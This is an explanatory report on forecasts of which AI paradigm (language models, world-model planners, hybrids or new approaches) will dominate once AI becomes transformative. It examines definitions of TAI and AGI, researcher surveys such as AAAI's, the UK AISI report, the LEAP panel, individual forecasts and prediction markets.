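# Which kind of AI will dominate when AI becomes transformative? Forecasts for language models, world models, hybrids and new approaches

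## What does it mean for an AI paradigm to dominate?

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) has moved between a few broad approaches since the 1950s. In the 1970s many researchers wrote rules by hand, after asking experts such as doctors how they reached their conclusions. Today's leading systems are neural networks, which adjust billions of internal numbers until their outputs fit the data. The best known are large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Many researchers expect bigger and better-trained language models to transform the economy. Others expect a different approach to do so first. Three startups working on alternatives (World Labs, AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence) each raised $1 billion or more in 2026, as the newsletter Transformer reported in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

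A family of AI systems that share an architecture, training method and way of acting is usually called a paradigm. People now estimate the probability that each paradigm will dominate, but their estimates are hard to compare. Two people who both give language models 70% may differ on when to judge the outcome, what still counts as a language model, and what it means to dominate.

### Transformative AI and AGI

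The first finishing line is transformative AI (TAI): AI whose effect on the economy and society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The term comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Because the short definition leaves a lot to judgment, Karnofsky added a longer one, which a system can meet in any of three ways:

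- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs of 2016, or behind more than half of all wages, at roughly what human workers cost.
- It is itself the technology that drives the transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

The jobs test is only about what systems can do, while the short definition is about how they have changed the world. Karnofsky notes that neither definition strictly implies the other. Other writers use the word more loosely. In *Beyond the AI Hype*, the Centre for Future Generations found meanings ranging from the reorganization of a few industries to a new industrial revolution, and adopted "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" as its own.

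The second finishing line is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. This definition concerns ability, so a system could meet it before anyone put it to use. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because that wording omits "cognitive", a strict reader might take it to include physical work such as plumbing.

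People can disagree about whether a given system is AGI. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But Mike Knoop, co-founder of the foundation whose benchmark featured heavily in the launch, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as TNW reported in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

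Either TAI or AGI could come first. Karnofsky's example of TAI without AGI is a system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to speed up technology dramatically, but remains poor at much of what people do. AGI without TAI is easier to picture, since AGI could exist before the economy has caught up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when its effects show up in productivity or labor markets. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, so the gap may be much shorter for AI, but a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major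 effect on labor until 2045 can still both be right. Forecast dates also depend heavily on what is being forecast. In one survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median year was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

If fifteen years separate AGI from the transformation of the economy, a rival approach has fifteen years to overtake the one that reached AGI first. A forecaster can therefore, without contradiction, expect a language model to reach AGI first and another kind of system to lead when the economy changes.

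### The four candidates

**Language models.** A large language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict text. The model reads a passage and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and developers adjust the network to make the correct token more likely, over trillions of tokens. They then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and they adjust it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Increasingly, these are tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing programs and mathematical proofs. Finally, developers give the model tools such as a web browser. GPT-6 Astra is a current example.

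**World-model planners.** A world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, in particular after an action. A world-model planner chooses what to do by searching over those predictions. For example, Meta's V-JEPA 2 predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every pixel. Meta's researchers trained it on video, then trained one version further on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. To have a robot arm move an object, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. The system considers many possible sequences of arm movements, predicts where each would lead, and picks the one that ends closest to the picture. It makes the first movement, then looks again before choosing the next. This method depends on accurate predictions. Wang, Bounou and colleagues point out in *AdaJEPA* (2026) that developers typically freeze such models after training, and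 that planning can fail when conditions differ from those in the training data. Some systems called world models are not planners. Google's Genie 3 turns a text prompt into a scene that a user can walk around in, but it does not choose the user's actions.

**Hybrids.** In a hybrid, a language model and another kind of component, such as a planner or a program that reasons with explicit symbols and rules, are both essential. Unreasonable Labs, a startup co-founded by the former DeepMind researcher Yuan Cao, is building one by joining a language model to a symbolic procedure. The company reports that when an engineer asked its platform for a strong, flexible and light 3D-printed sheet, the platform proposed a lattice of scales like those on a butterfly's wing. The newsletter Transformer's writer and editor then gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, and got designs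 that looked passable to them. The definition is hard to apply because whether a component is essential depends on what would happen without it. In this informal test, the absence of a symbolic procedure may have made little difference.

**New approaches.** The last candidate is a paradigm that nobody has discovered, or that nobody has tried at large scale. Ineffable Intelligence is pursuing one of the untried kind. It is the startup of David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind. Silver wants systems that learn entirely from their own trial and error, with no human data, as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games in 2017. The company has no product yet. Reinforcement learning is decades old and every leading language model is trained with it, but nobody has shown at scale a general system that gets all of its intelligence that way. Other experiments are much smaller.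 *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a competition in abstract reasoning, describes networks that achieve competitive results with no pretraining and only 7 million parameters, compared with the hundreds of billions that large language models can have.

### Architecture, training and deployment

Forecasts often treat "transformer", "language model" and "agent" as the same thing. They belong to separate decisions that a developer makes.

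Architecture is the way the network is wired. Nearly all language models use the transformer, a design from 2017 that passes tokens through a stack of blocks, each of which lets every token draw on information from others. V-JEPA 2 is also made of transformers, so the forecast "transformers will win" is more likely to be correct than "language models will win", but much less informative. A language model could also be built without a transformer.

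Astra may be a mild case of this. Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* that part of the model is a "looped" transformer, which sends tokens through the same blocks several times. One small open model of this kind runs text through 22 blocks twice, so it gets 44 steps of processing but stores weights for only 22. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the company had limited its use of the technique. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model design, thought after the release that Astra's use of looping was highly likely but still unconfirmed, and called looping an architectural tweak. A bet on the standard transformer would lose because of looping only if its terms were very strict.

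The categories already overlap in how models are trained. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. So Astra has learned from video too, although partly through transcripts and captions, and OpenAI describes the data as meant for a "text-output model". V-JEPA 2 differs from Astra less in its use of video than in what it learns to predict from the video.

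The next step is reinforcement learning, which Raschka says developers use to teach a model to operate a computer. The model receives a task and a screenshot and responds with a click or a key press. Other software carries out the action on a real machine and returns a new screenshot. This repeats until the task succeeds or fails, and the result becomes the training signal. The model therefore learns from the consequences of its actions. Critics often say this kind of learning is what language models lack, but so far it happens mostly on tasks where software can check whether the model succeeded.

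Deployment is what surrounds the trained model. On its own, the model takes in text and returns text. An agent is a model inside a harness, the software that feeds it information, runs its commands and stores its notes. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can keep notes during a long job and search earlier parts of the work that no longer fit in its input.

A model's score can depend heavily on the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize measured Astra at 62.7% with its standard harness and at 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The second run also cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000. If a forecast had set its threshold at 90%, Astra would have met it only with the second harness.

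### Three senses of "dominate"

A paradigm might dominate by reaching the threshold for transformative AI first, by generating the largest share of the economic value, or by supplying the component that contributes most to a system's capabilities. Astra combines text pretraining, reinforcement learning and tools, so its label depends on which meaning of dominance a forecaster uses.

| Sense of "dominate" | What a judge has to find out | Label for Astra |
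|---|---|---|
| First to reach the threshold | Which complete system crossed first | Language model, if it has crossed |
| Largest share of economic value | Which systems the money goes to | Language model, or hybrid if the tools get part of the credit |
| Component that does most of the work | What each part contributes | Text prediction, reinforcement learning or a world model, depending on the task |

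The first row is the simplest. Brockman thinks a language model has already won the race to AGI, while Knoop thinks the race is still open. Nobody in that exchange disputes that Astra is a language model. But a paradigm could reach AGI six months before the others and still hold only a small part of the market ten years later.

Economic value is harder to credit to one paradigm, because customers pay for finished work. In one OpenAI demonstration, Astra lays out a circuit board in KiCad, a conventional design program full of hand-written rules. If the model and KiCad are both essential to the board, a judge could call the combination a hybrid. I don't expect many would, because the definition of a language model above allows for tools. But a forecaster who doesn't say how to count such combinations could claim to be right either way. With four candidates, a paradigm could also have the largest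 share with only 35% of the value.

The third sense produces the widest disagreement. Language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, mostly on text, while reinforcement learning accounts for much of their recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, as the newsletter Transformer explains. Which kind of training does more of the "work" therefore depends on whether the word means knowing things or getting things done. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, ARC Prize observed Astra turning unfamiliar environments into "compact symbolic world models", writing down the mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. Advocates of world models can take this as evidence that such models were what AI had been missing, while advocates of language models can reply that a language model produced the rules by itself, without a separate module. Both would be describing the same runs, so more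 results from the benchmark would not settle the disagreement.

### Forecasts with an "if"

One more piece of vocabulary is necessary. A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another happens. Suppose someone is sure that AGI will arrive eventually, thinks it equally likely to come before 2035 or later, and gives language models a 90% chance of being first in the early case and 40% in the late one:

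- AGI before 2035: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
- AGI in 2035 or later: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20

The overall probability for language models is the sum, 65%. A second person might accept both conditional figures but give only a 20% chance to AGI before 2035. Their total would be 0.18 + 0.32, or 50%. The two forecasts for language models differ by 15 points only because the two people disagree about when AGI will arrive.

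## What do surveys of AI researchers show?

Surveys of AI researchers usually cover when a milestone will arrive, and rarely which kind of system will reach it. The closest result on the second question comes from a 2025 survey in which 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce AGI. That result is narrower than press accounts suggest, and a government institute that asked different people got different answers.

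### Who answered the AAAI survey

The 76% comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Its president at the time, Francesca Rossi of IBM, recruited 24 experienced researchers to write a report on the future of the field, which AAAI (2025) published in March. The panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and also sent a long questionnaire to the whole AAAI community. Meredith Ellison, the society's executive director, said in Association Adviser's *Collaborative AI Conversations* (2026) that the aim was to hear from as many people as possible, "not just the smaller cadre of experts".

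The survey drew 475 responses. Of the respondents, 67% were mainly affiliated with academia and 19% with corporate research. About 20% were students, and 53% were in North America. People chose whether to take part, and the report's introduction gives no response rate. The society's 2026 conference had 10,000 attendees, so the respondents are probably a small fraction of those who could have answered.

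Respondents also chose which of the report's topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI (robots and other systems with bodies). The figure was 36% for *AI Perception vs. Reality* (2025), a chapter on hype chaired by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. That chapter includes a warning about self-selection. If the AGI questions drew a similar share of respondents, the 76% is a share of about 150 to 260 people.

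Self-selection could have biased the result in either direction. Sarma and colleagues note that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people optimistic about the field. But a questionnaire with a section on hype could also attract people tired of it. Of those who answered that section, 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matches reality.

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 randomly selected researchers who had recently published AI papers. Despite the random sampling, the survey, conducted in the summer of 2024, had a response rate of only 7.6%, with 4,260 usable answers. It focused on attitudes and worries, and the team argues that surveys asking researchers for predictions hide how uncertain and varied scientific opinion is. They view the AAAI survey more favourably, as one that asked researchers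 to reflect on their own field. But its 76% figure is still a prediction about whether a method will eventually work.

### How "current AI approaches" became "LLMs"

In the AAAI report, the 76% are the respondents who considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that AGI would come from "scaling up current AI approaches". Journalists changed this wording in several ways. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that 76% of the 475 respondents had doubts about "the scaling up of large language models (LLMs)". The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* refers to language models in the headline but "existing AI systems" in the text. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, a reprint of a Nature article, changed the question to whether neural networks alone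 would be enough. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reported that the field was pursuing AGI "the wrong way". A 2025 Fortune story presented the survey as apparent support for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had said that scaling up language models would not be enough to reach human-level AI.

These claims differ. In early 2025, "current AI approaches" could have covered language models, video generators, game-playing systems, robots that learn in simulation and programs that reason with formal logic. Someone might have thought language models were hopeless but expected an existing kind of world-model planner to work at a larger scale. Taking the question literally, that person should have answered "likely", but they would be a skeptic under Live Science's version of the question.

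The word "scaling" is ambiguous too. Models that reason at length before answering were new when the survey ran, and respondents could have counted the reinforcement learning used to train them as scaling or as a new approach. This makes the result hard to judge even now. If OpenAI's president is right that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, a respondent among the 76% can still argue that reinforcement learning and a good harness made the difference, rather than scale.

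Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the panelists, gave Live Science a reason to doubt current approaches, which he said all train large feedforward circuits. In these circuits, information passes through a fixed series of steps in one direction. Russell thinks they have to be enormous to represent some concepts even approximately, and that they end up as something like a lookup table with gaps. That would explain why ordinary players can beat Go programs that are supposed to be superhuman. If he is right, the problem affects not only language models but also world-model planners built from the same kind of network.

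Russell also described the gains from scaling since GPT-4 as "incremental and expensive", and some respondents pointed out that benchmark scores were flat and that GPT-5 had not been released. This part of the argument is now outdated, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra eighteen months after AAAI published its report.

### A share of people is not a probability

It is tempting to turn the result around and say that researchers give language models a 24% chance. This would be wrong even if AAAI had asked about language models. The survey counted how many people chose a verbal label, and "unlikely" might mean 40% to one person and 5% to another. Two invented groups of 100 people show how much room that leaves:

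| | The 76 who choose "unlikely" or "very unlikely" | The other 24 | Average probability that scaling works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40% each | 90% each | 52% |
| Group B | 5% each | 60% each | 18% |

Both groups would produce the same headline, although Group A on average thinks scaling slightly more likely to work than not.

The 76% figure also doesn't show which alternative would win. Answers to other questions in the survey are more relevant, but they seem to favor different alternatives. Among people who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. This looks like support for hybrids, although "half" could mean half of the code, the computing time or the steps in an argument. Of those who answered the questions on embodied AI, 75% agreed that embodiment is important for the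 future of AI research, which looks more like support for systems that learn by acting in the world.

In the chapter on reasoning, the panelists who ran the study observe that formal methods are less fashionable than generative AI and suggest that researchers may need to communicate the importance of these methods better. According to IBM's *Beyond big models*, Rossi, who also helped run the study, thinks that if AGI ever arrives, it will come from combining neural networks with structured reasoning.

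Someone can also doubt that scaling is enough and still expect language models to dominate. The 76% could include researchers who think language models need one more idea, such as a better form of memory, and that their developers will find it before any rival approach is ready. It could also include researchers who think nothing will ever produce AGI.

### What people who believe in scaling worry about

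The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) interviewed almost the opposite group of experts for a report that also draws on a literature review and a workshop with its own researchers. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* summarizes that report. Most of the interviewees believe that continuing to scale language models will be enough to reach AGI, which AISI uses to mean AI that can automate most cognitive labor. AISI chose them deliberately, to study what could hold AGI back in the relatively near future, and warns readers not to take the report as the full range of expert opinion.

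Even so, the report lists eight limitations of current systems. The summary describes six:

- Models do best in fields such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. A business strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and even then it is hard to tell which decision was responsible.
- People still had the advantage on tasks of more than a few hours. However, the length of software tasks that models could complete was doubling about every seven months.
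- Models struggled in messy real situations. When Anthropic put a Claude model in charge of a vending machine, it failed to make a profit.
- Models make confident mistakes, and small errors compound over a long task. (A system that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time.)
- Models adapt poorly to a particular job. Some experts thought AGI would be impossible without continual learning, in which a model keeps improving from experience after its release.
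- Models rarely came up with original ideas of scientific value, which most of the experts considered a major shortcoming.

The complaint about originality quickly became outdated, at least in mathematics. In 2025, a quarter of the experts in a survey that Sarma and colleagues cite gave AI only a 30% chance of solving, by 2040, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open questions. An AI-assisted proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, came in November 2026.

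The skeptics would agree with much of the AISI list. According to The Decoder, the AAAI researchers complained that current systems plan poorly over long periods, cannot learn continuously and lack the structured memory of events that people have. They also cited weak causal reasoning and a poor grasp of physical reality. The two groups disagree more about whether further scaling will fix language models' weaknesses than about what those weaknesses are. If AISI had mainly interviewed people who share LeCun's view, they might have cited the same failure to learn on the job as a reason to abandon language models.

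### Three camps

Sarma and colleagues, who wrote their report for the research organization RAND, sort expert opinion into three camps:

| Camp | What its members expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | More computing power and AI-assisted research will be enough, and better algorithms matter much less | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s |
| Paradigm-shift advocates | Deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) is a sound foundation, but AGI needs substantial new ideas as well | AGI in the 2030s or 2040s, or in the 2050s or later if the new ideas have to be radical |
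| Economic skeptics | Whatever AI becomes able to do, the economy will take a long time to change | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

Most of AISI's interviewees hold views close to the first row of the table. The AAAI skeptics mostly seem to fit the second, although some may reject deep learning or the idea of AGI altogether, and the table has no row for those views.

The first two camps disagree about whether scaling can supply what language models lack. LeCun argues that language models lack world models, sensory grounding and the ability to plan. He doesn't expect more computing power to provide these, so he wants networks that learn abstract representations of the world by observing it. Scaling maximalists expect more computing power to provide whatever is missing, with some help from AI systems that do AI research. A person can reject scaling and still expect human-level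 AI fairly soon. LeCun has put it "several years if not a decade" away, with a chance of much longer.

The second camp is too broad to match any one of the four candidates in this forecast. Some think better architectures, or a closer link between neural networks and symbolic reasoning, would be enough. A judge could classify the resulting system as either a language model or a hybrid. Others blame a shortage of data, brittleness or a lack of causal understanding, and expect a more radical departure from current methods.

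Economic skeptics expect AI to change the economy slowly because factories, regulators and organizations are slow to change. They can hold this view whatever they think about scaling, and some of them expect very capable AI soon. If they are right, rival approaches will have time to catch up after AGI arrives. AAAI's question about scaling covered only progress up to AGI, so the answers don't show which respondents are economic skeptics.

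### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Another way to survey experts is to ask for numbers and return to the same people later. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from its eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. For this wave, AGI meant a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

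- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. If this happens, the median expert date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date of 2047.

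The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. If the conditional probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it would reach 62.5% around 2057, bringing the overall chance to 50%. This calculation is rough, since the two medians may not come from the same people.

The definition is also strict. AGI would not count as achieved if AI lagged behind in even one office profession, so a panelist could accept all of OpenAI's measurements of Astra and still answer 2050. A more general reason for caution is a pattern, described by Sarma and colleagues, in which forecasters place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they are asked. The evidence for this pattern is limited, but both of the panel's dates, 24 and 21 years after the survey, fit it.

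The same experts expect large effects on society sooner than AGI. When asked how AI would rank among technologies by 2040, they gave an average probability of 24% to the level of agriculture and 11% to the level above it, which is reserved for events such as the rise of humans. The total is 35%, compared with about 20% for AGI by 2039, calculated by the same method as before (0.8 × 0.25). Part of the gap may come from comparing averages with medians. Many panelists may also think that AI could transform society while remaining poor at some professions, much as in Karnofsky's example of an AI scientist.

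AI progress nearly matched the panel's shorter-term forecast before the survey closed. METR, a research group, tracks the longest software tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by how long they take humans. The median expert expected the best model at the end of 2026 to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success. On May 8, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

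The Forecasting Research Institute also asked panelists what would enable or block AGI by 2040, the question in that survey wave most relevant to which kind of AI will dominate. Its published highlights leave out the answers and give no probability for any architecture. None of the surveys described here asked people to divide 100% probability among language models, world-model planners, hybrids and new approaches. A panelist who forecast AGI in 2050 might expect language models to reach it slowly, or to stall until someone invents a replacement in the 2040s.

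Even a percentage from a panel like this may be a predicted share of votes rather than a probability. In the first wave, in 2025, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and forecast what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each one as the best match. The average for rapid progress was 23%, which the organizers presented as a 23% chance. Critics pointed out that a panelist who was certain that 23% of colleagues would choose "rapid" would have given the same answer as one who thought this only slightly more likely than not. The organizers corrected the wording in December 2025. The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids this problem because panelists estimated the probability that agreement would exceed 50%.

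## What probabilities have individuals and prediction markets given?

One researcher has given about a 65% chance that language models will be the approach that reaches AGI, if AGI arrives before 2035. Other people and several small prediction markets have given probabilities from 19% to 95% for events that sound similar. Much of that spread comes from differences in how the events are defined.

### Ryan Greenblatt's 65%

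Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gave the 65% figure in a 2025 discussion with Steven Byrnes, who expects a different approach to dominate. It is Greenblatt's probability that language models will have "basically scaled to AGI" and been the key paradigm.

Greenblatt defines language models broadly, including systems whose developers start from a language model and then use reinforcement learning to teach it to act as an agent. GPT-6 Astra qualifies, and so would a successor that got most of its training from reinforcement learning. A system that learned only by trial and error, which David Silver wants to build, would not. Greenblatt also says that by AGI he means the full automation of AI research and development. A language model could reach that point while still being worse than a good lawyer at legal work, and it would then meet his standard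 but not the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's.

Greenblatt called the view not very well considered and thought he might change it substantially. He found it hard to imagine that more thought would move his estimate above 90% or below 30%. At 30%, he would consider some other approach more than twice as likely as language models.

His figure for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is much lower. He gave about a 30% chance that developers would build it basically by scaling language models, and said he was even more confused about this question. The drop would make sense if language models automate AI research and then help invent their replacement. If both figures apply to the same futures, and a language model could only scale to superintelligence by passing through AGI, Greenblatt's figures imply that language models leading at AGI would have a 46% chance (0.30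 ÷ 0.65) of still leading at superintelligence.

He also gave about a 10% chance of a sudden leap worth at least two years of overall progress before AI can fully automate AI research. Even if every such leap came from a rival paradigm, that would account for only part of the 35% he leaves for rivals. He seems to expect that a new approach would usually start out poor and improve over time, giving forecasters a chance to notice it.

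In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a bit below 30%. He did not give a new probability for which paradigm will dominate, but earlier automation probably favors language models because other approaches have less time to catch up.

### Why the cut-off year matters

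One reader replied that Greenblatt should move the cut-off from 2035 to 2030 or 2032. The reader argued that by then companies will have used up the easily available training data and will need to build new chip factories to keep adding computing power. Scaling without new ideas would then take two decades at best, which is long enough for someone to find a method that needs less data. If language models have not automated AI research by 2032 at the latest, the reader would treat that as strong evidence that AGI needs a new paradigm.

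Accepting this argument doesn't require rejecting the 65%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of the chance of AGI before 2035 falls before 2031, and that language models win 85% of those cases but only 35% of the later ones. Then:

- AGI before 2031: 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.51
- AGI from 2031 to 2034: 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14

The total is 65%. The same person could truthfully report 85% with the earlier cut-off and 65% with the later one.

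The claim that data is running out is open to challenge. In an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, Hassabis saw some truth in it but said that developers could still get a lot more from existing data and architectures. Reinforcement learning also generates its own training signal wherever a computer can check the answer. The argument about chip factories doesn't depend on the claim about data.

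### A skeptic's 20%

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety, gave a much lower combined chance of about 20% that language models would scale to a transformative technology, a runaway acceleration of progress or human extinction. Ruthenis, commenting on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), was also more sure than ever that language models would not scale to AGI.

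These statements are consistent because Ruthenis defines AGI by what happens inside the system. A flowchart large enough to list the right action for every possible series of observations would behave exactly like a general intelligence, but Ruthenis would not call it one, because it only looks up answers. A smaller flowchart would be a worse imitation. Ruthenis thinks of language models as imitations of this kind, which could transform the world if developers made them big enough, but expects computing power to run out first. Someone who defines AGI by ability might say that a language model had reached AGI when Ruthenis would say it had not. The 20% is therefore closer to a forecast about transformative AI.

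Part of Ruthenis's evidence comes from several months of using two models that are now old, OpenAI's o3 for mathematical research and Claude Opus 4.1 for coding. Both showed less agency and understanding than Ruthenis had expected. Ruthenis also acknowledged that models might become transformative within the decade if their time horizons kept growing until they could do tasks of more than a month. Greenblatt expected models to pass that mark by the end of 2026, with horizons of years to decades at 50% reliability, but only on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check.

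Ruthenis also argues from the history of Cyc, a project to build AI by having people type in common knowledge as logical statements. By Ruthenis's account, Cyc took $200 million and 2,000 person-years to reach 30 million statements, and never started to learn on its own. Ruthenis thinks AI companies are repeating the mistake on a larger scale by paying doctors and PhDs to write training examples. The comparison is weak in one respect, as Ruthenis partly concedes, because the training process now finds the rules, which is dramatically more efficient than having people write them.

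### Demis Hassabis's even odds

In 2026, Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, asked Demis Hassabis how much of the final design for AGI already exists. In Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis put the odds at "about 50-50" between existing techniques scaling all the way to AGI with incremental innovation and one or two big ideas still being missing. His list of unsolved problems includes continual learning, long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory, and making systems more consistent from one task to the next.

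Hassabis's answer is compatible with a probability of anywhere from about 50% to nearly 100% for language models, depending on how a judge classifies a system that includes the missing ideas. When Tan asked about large-scale pretraining, reinforcement learning from human feedback and step-by-step reasoning, Hassabis was "pretty sure" that all of them would be part of the final system, and couldn't see how they would turn out to be a dead end. If the missing idea is a better memory that developers add to a language model, most people would still call the result a language model, but they might call it a hybrid if the missing idea is a separate planner.

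The "nearly 100%" refers to foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data and need not be mainly about text. Hassabis told Kantrowitz he was sure that large foundation models would be "the key component" of AGI, and that the only debate was whether they would be the sole component. Google built Gemini to handle images, audio and video from the start. Hassabis also considers world models essential for long-term planning and wants to merge them with Gemini in a single model. Even if he is right, people could disagree about whether the result counts as a language model.

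His estimates, or at least his wording, changed during 2026. In January he leaned toward thinking that AGI needs one or two more breakthroughs, which suggests he put the odds of that somewhat above 50%, and he placed AGI five to ten years away. By May, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he expected it around 2030 and saw 2029 as possible, because he had become more confident that the industry was on the right technical path. His standard for AGI is high and includes the creativity to produce a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art, as well as the physical skill of an athlete.

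A low probability that current methods are enough for AGI doesn't necessarily mean the forecaster expects a delay. Zvi quotes the investor Paul Graham's impression that people inside AI companies believe AGI needs several new discoveries, but also believe these will keep coming at the usual rate.

### Will the first AGI be a transformer?

Prediction markets turn such opinions into prices. In a typical market, a "yes" share pays 1 unit if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 0.44 corresponds to a 44% chance. Most of the markets on AI architecture are on Manifold, which uses play money, as The Information notes. Traders there can lose reputation but not real money.

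Traders in Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* put the chance at 51% on February 1, 2026, and at 44% on February 23. Manifold cancels the bets if no AGI arrives by 2049, so these probabilities are conditional on AGI arriving by then.

The rules define a transformer by how information moves between tokens. A network that processes text has to combine information from different words, for example to connect "it" with the noun it refers to. Attention, the transformer's central mechanism, computes a weight for each available token and adds up the tokens' information in those proportions. State-space layers, used in designs such as Mamba, instead keep a running summary that they update at each token. This takes less computation for long texts, but the summary can lose details.

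Some models contain both attention and state-space layers. Under the market's rules, such a model counts as a transformer only if attention does more than half of the mixing, measured by the number of parameters in the relevant layers. If a model has 40 mixing layers of equal size, of which 10 use attention and 30 are state-space layers, attention accounts for 25% of the mixing and the market would resolve "no". But developers could still train that model on text, add reinforcement learning and give it a web browser, as they do now, and people would call it a language model.

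The error can also go the other way, because the market would resolve "yes" if a world-model planner made of transformers, like V-JEPA 2, became the first AGI. A trader who is optimistic about language models might still bet against transformers, expecting a new architecture to replace them. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, to study new architectures, according to the publication Transformer.

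The 50% line is also hard to apply. The rules accept linear attention, a variant that needs less computation, although a model can compute it by keeping a running summary much as a state-space layer does. Leading companies also rarely publish how many parameters each kind of layer has. When outsiders can't tell, the rules rely on how the developers market the model, so a company could change the outcome by calling its system "post-transformer" to make it sound new.

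### A looser definition with a lower price

Manifold's *Will the first robotic AGI be developed using a transformer-like architecture?* uses a much looser definition. It allows memory, recurrent connections and convolutional layers (which mix neighboring pieces of the input), as long as the core uses self-attention or something close to it. The model with 10 attention layers and 30 others would probably count. This should make "yes" more likely, but the market's probability was only 31%, with eight traders.

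The deadline may explain this. If nobody has presented good evidence of a transformer-like robotic AGI by 2100, this market resolves "no", whereas the first market would cancel its bets. The 31% therefore combines the chance that robotic AGI arrives by 2100 with the chance that it is transformer-like. If traders thought there was an 80% chance of robotic AGI by then, the price would imply a 39% chance (0.31 ÷ 0.8) that it will be transformer-like if it arrives. If they thought the chance of arrival was 40%, the price would imply 78%.

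One commenter asked what "at its core" means for a system with several transformers and other parts but no obvious center. The rules don't cover this case. The first market does have a rule for systems with several models, which is to judge the model that does most of the reasoning and planning.

### Can language models reach AGI?

As of May 2026, traders in Manifold's *Will tweaking current Large Language Models (LLMs) lead us to achieving Artificial General Intelligence* put the probability at 19%. The market had 27 traders, the most of any of these Manifold markets with a visible count. Its rules on tools are better than most markets'. A system can use other models for images or sound, as long as its decisions and problem-solving go through the language model.

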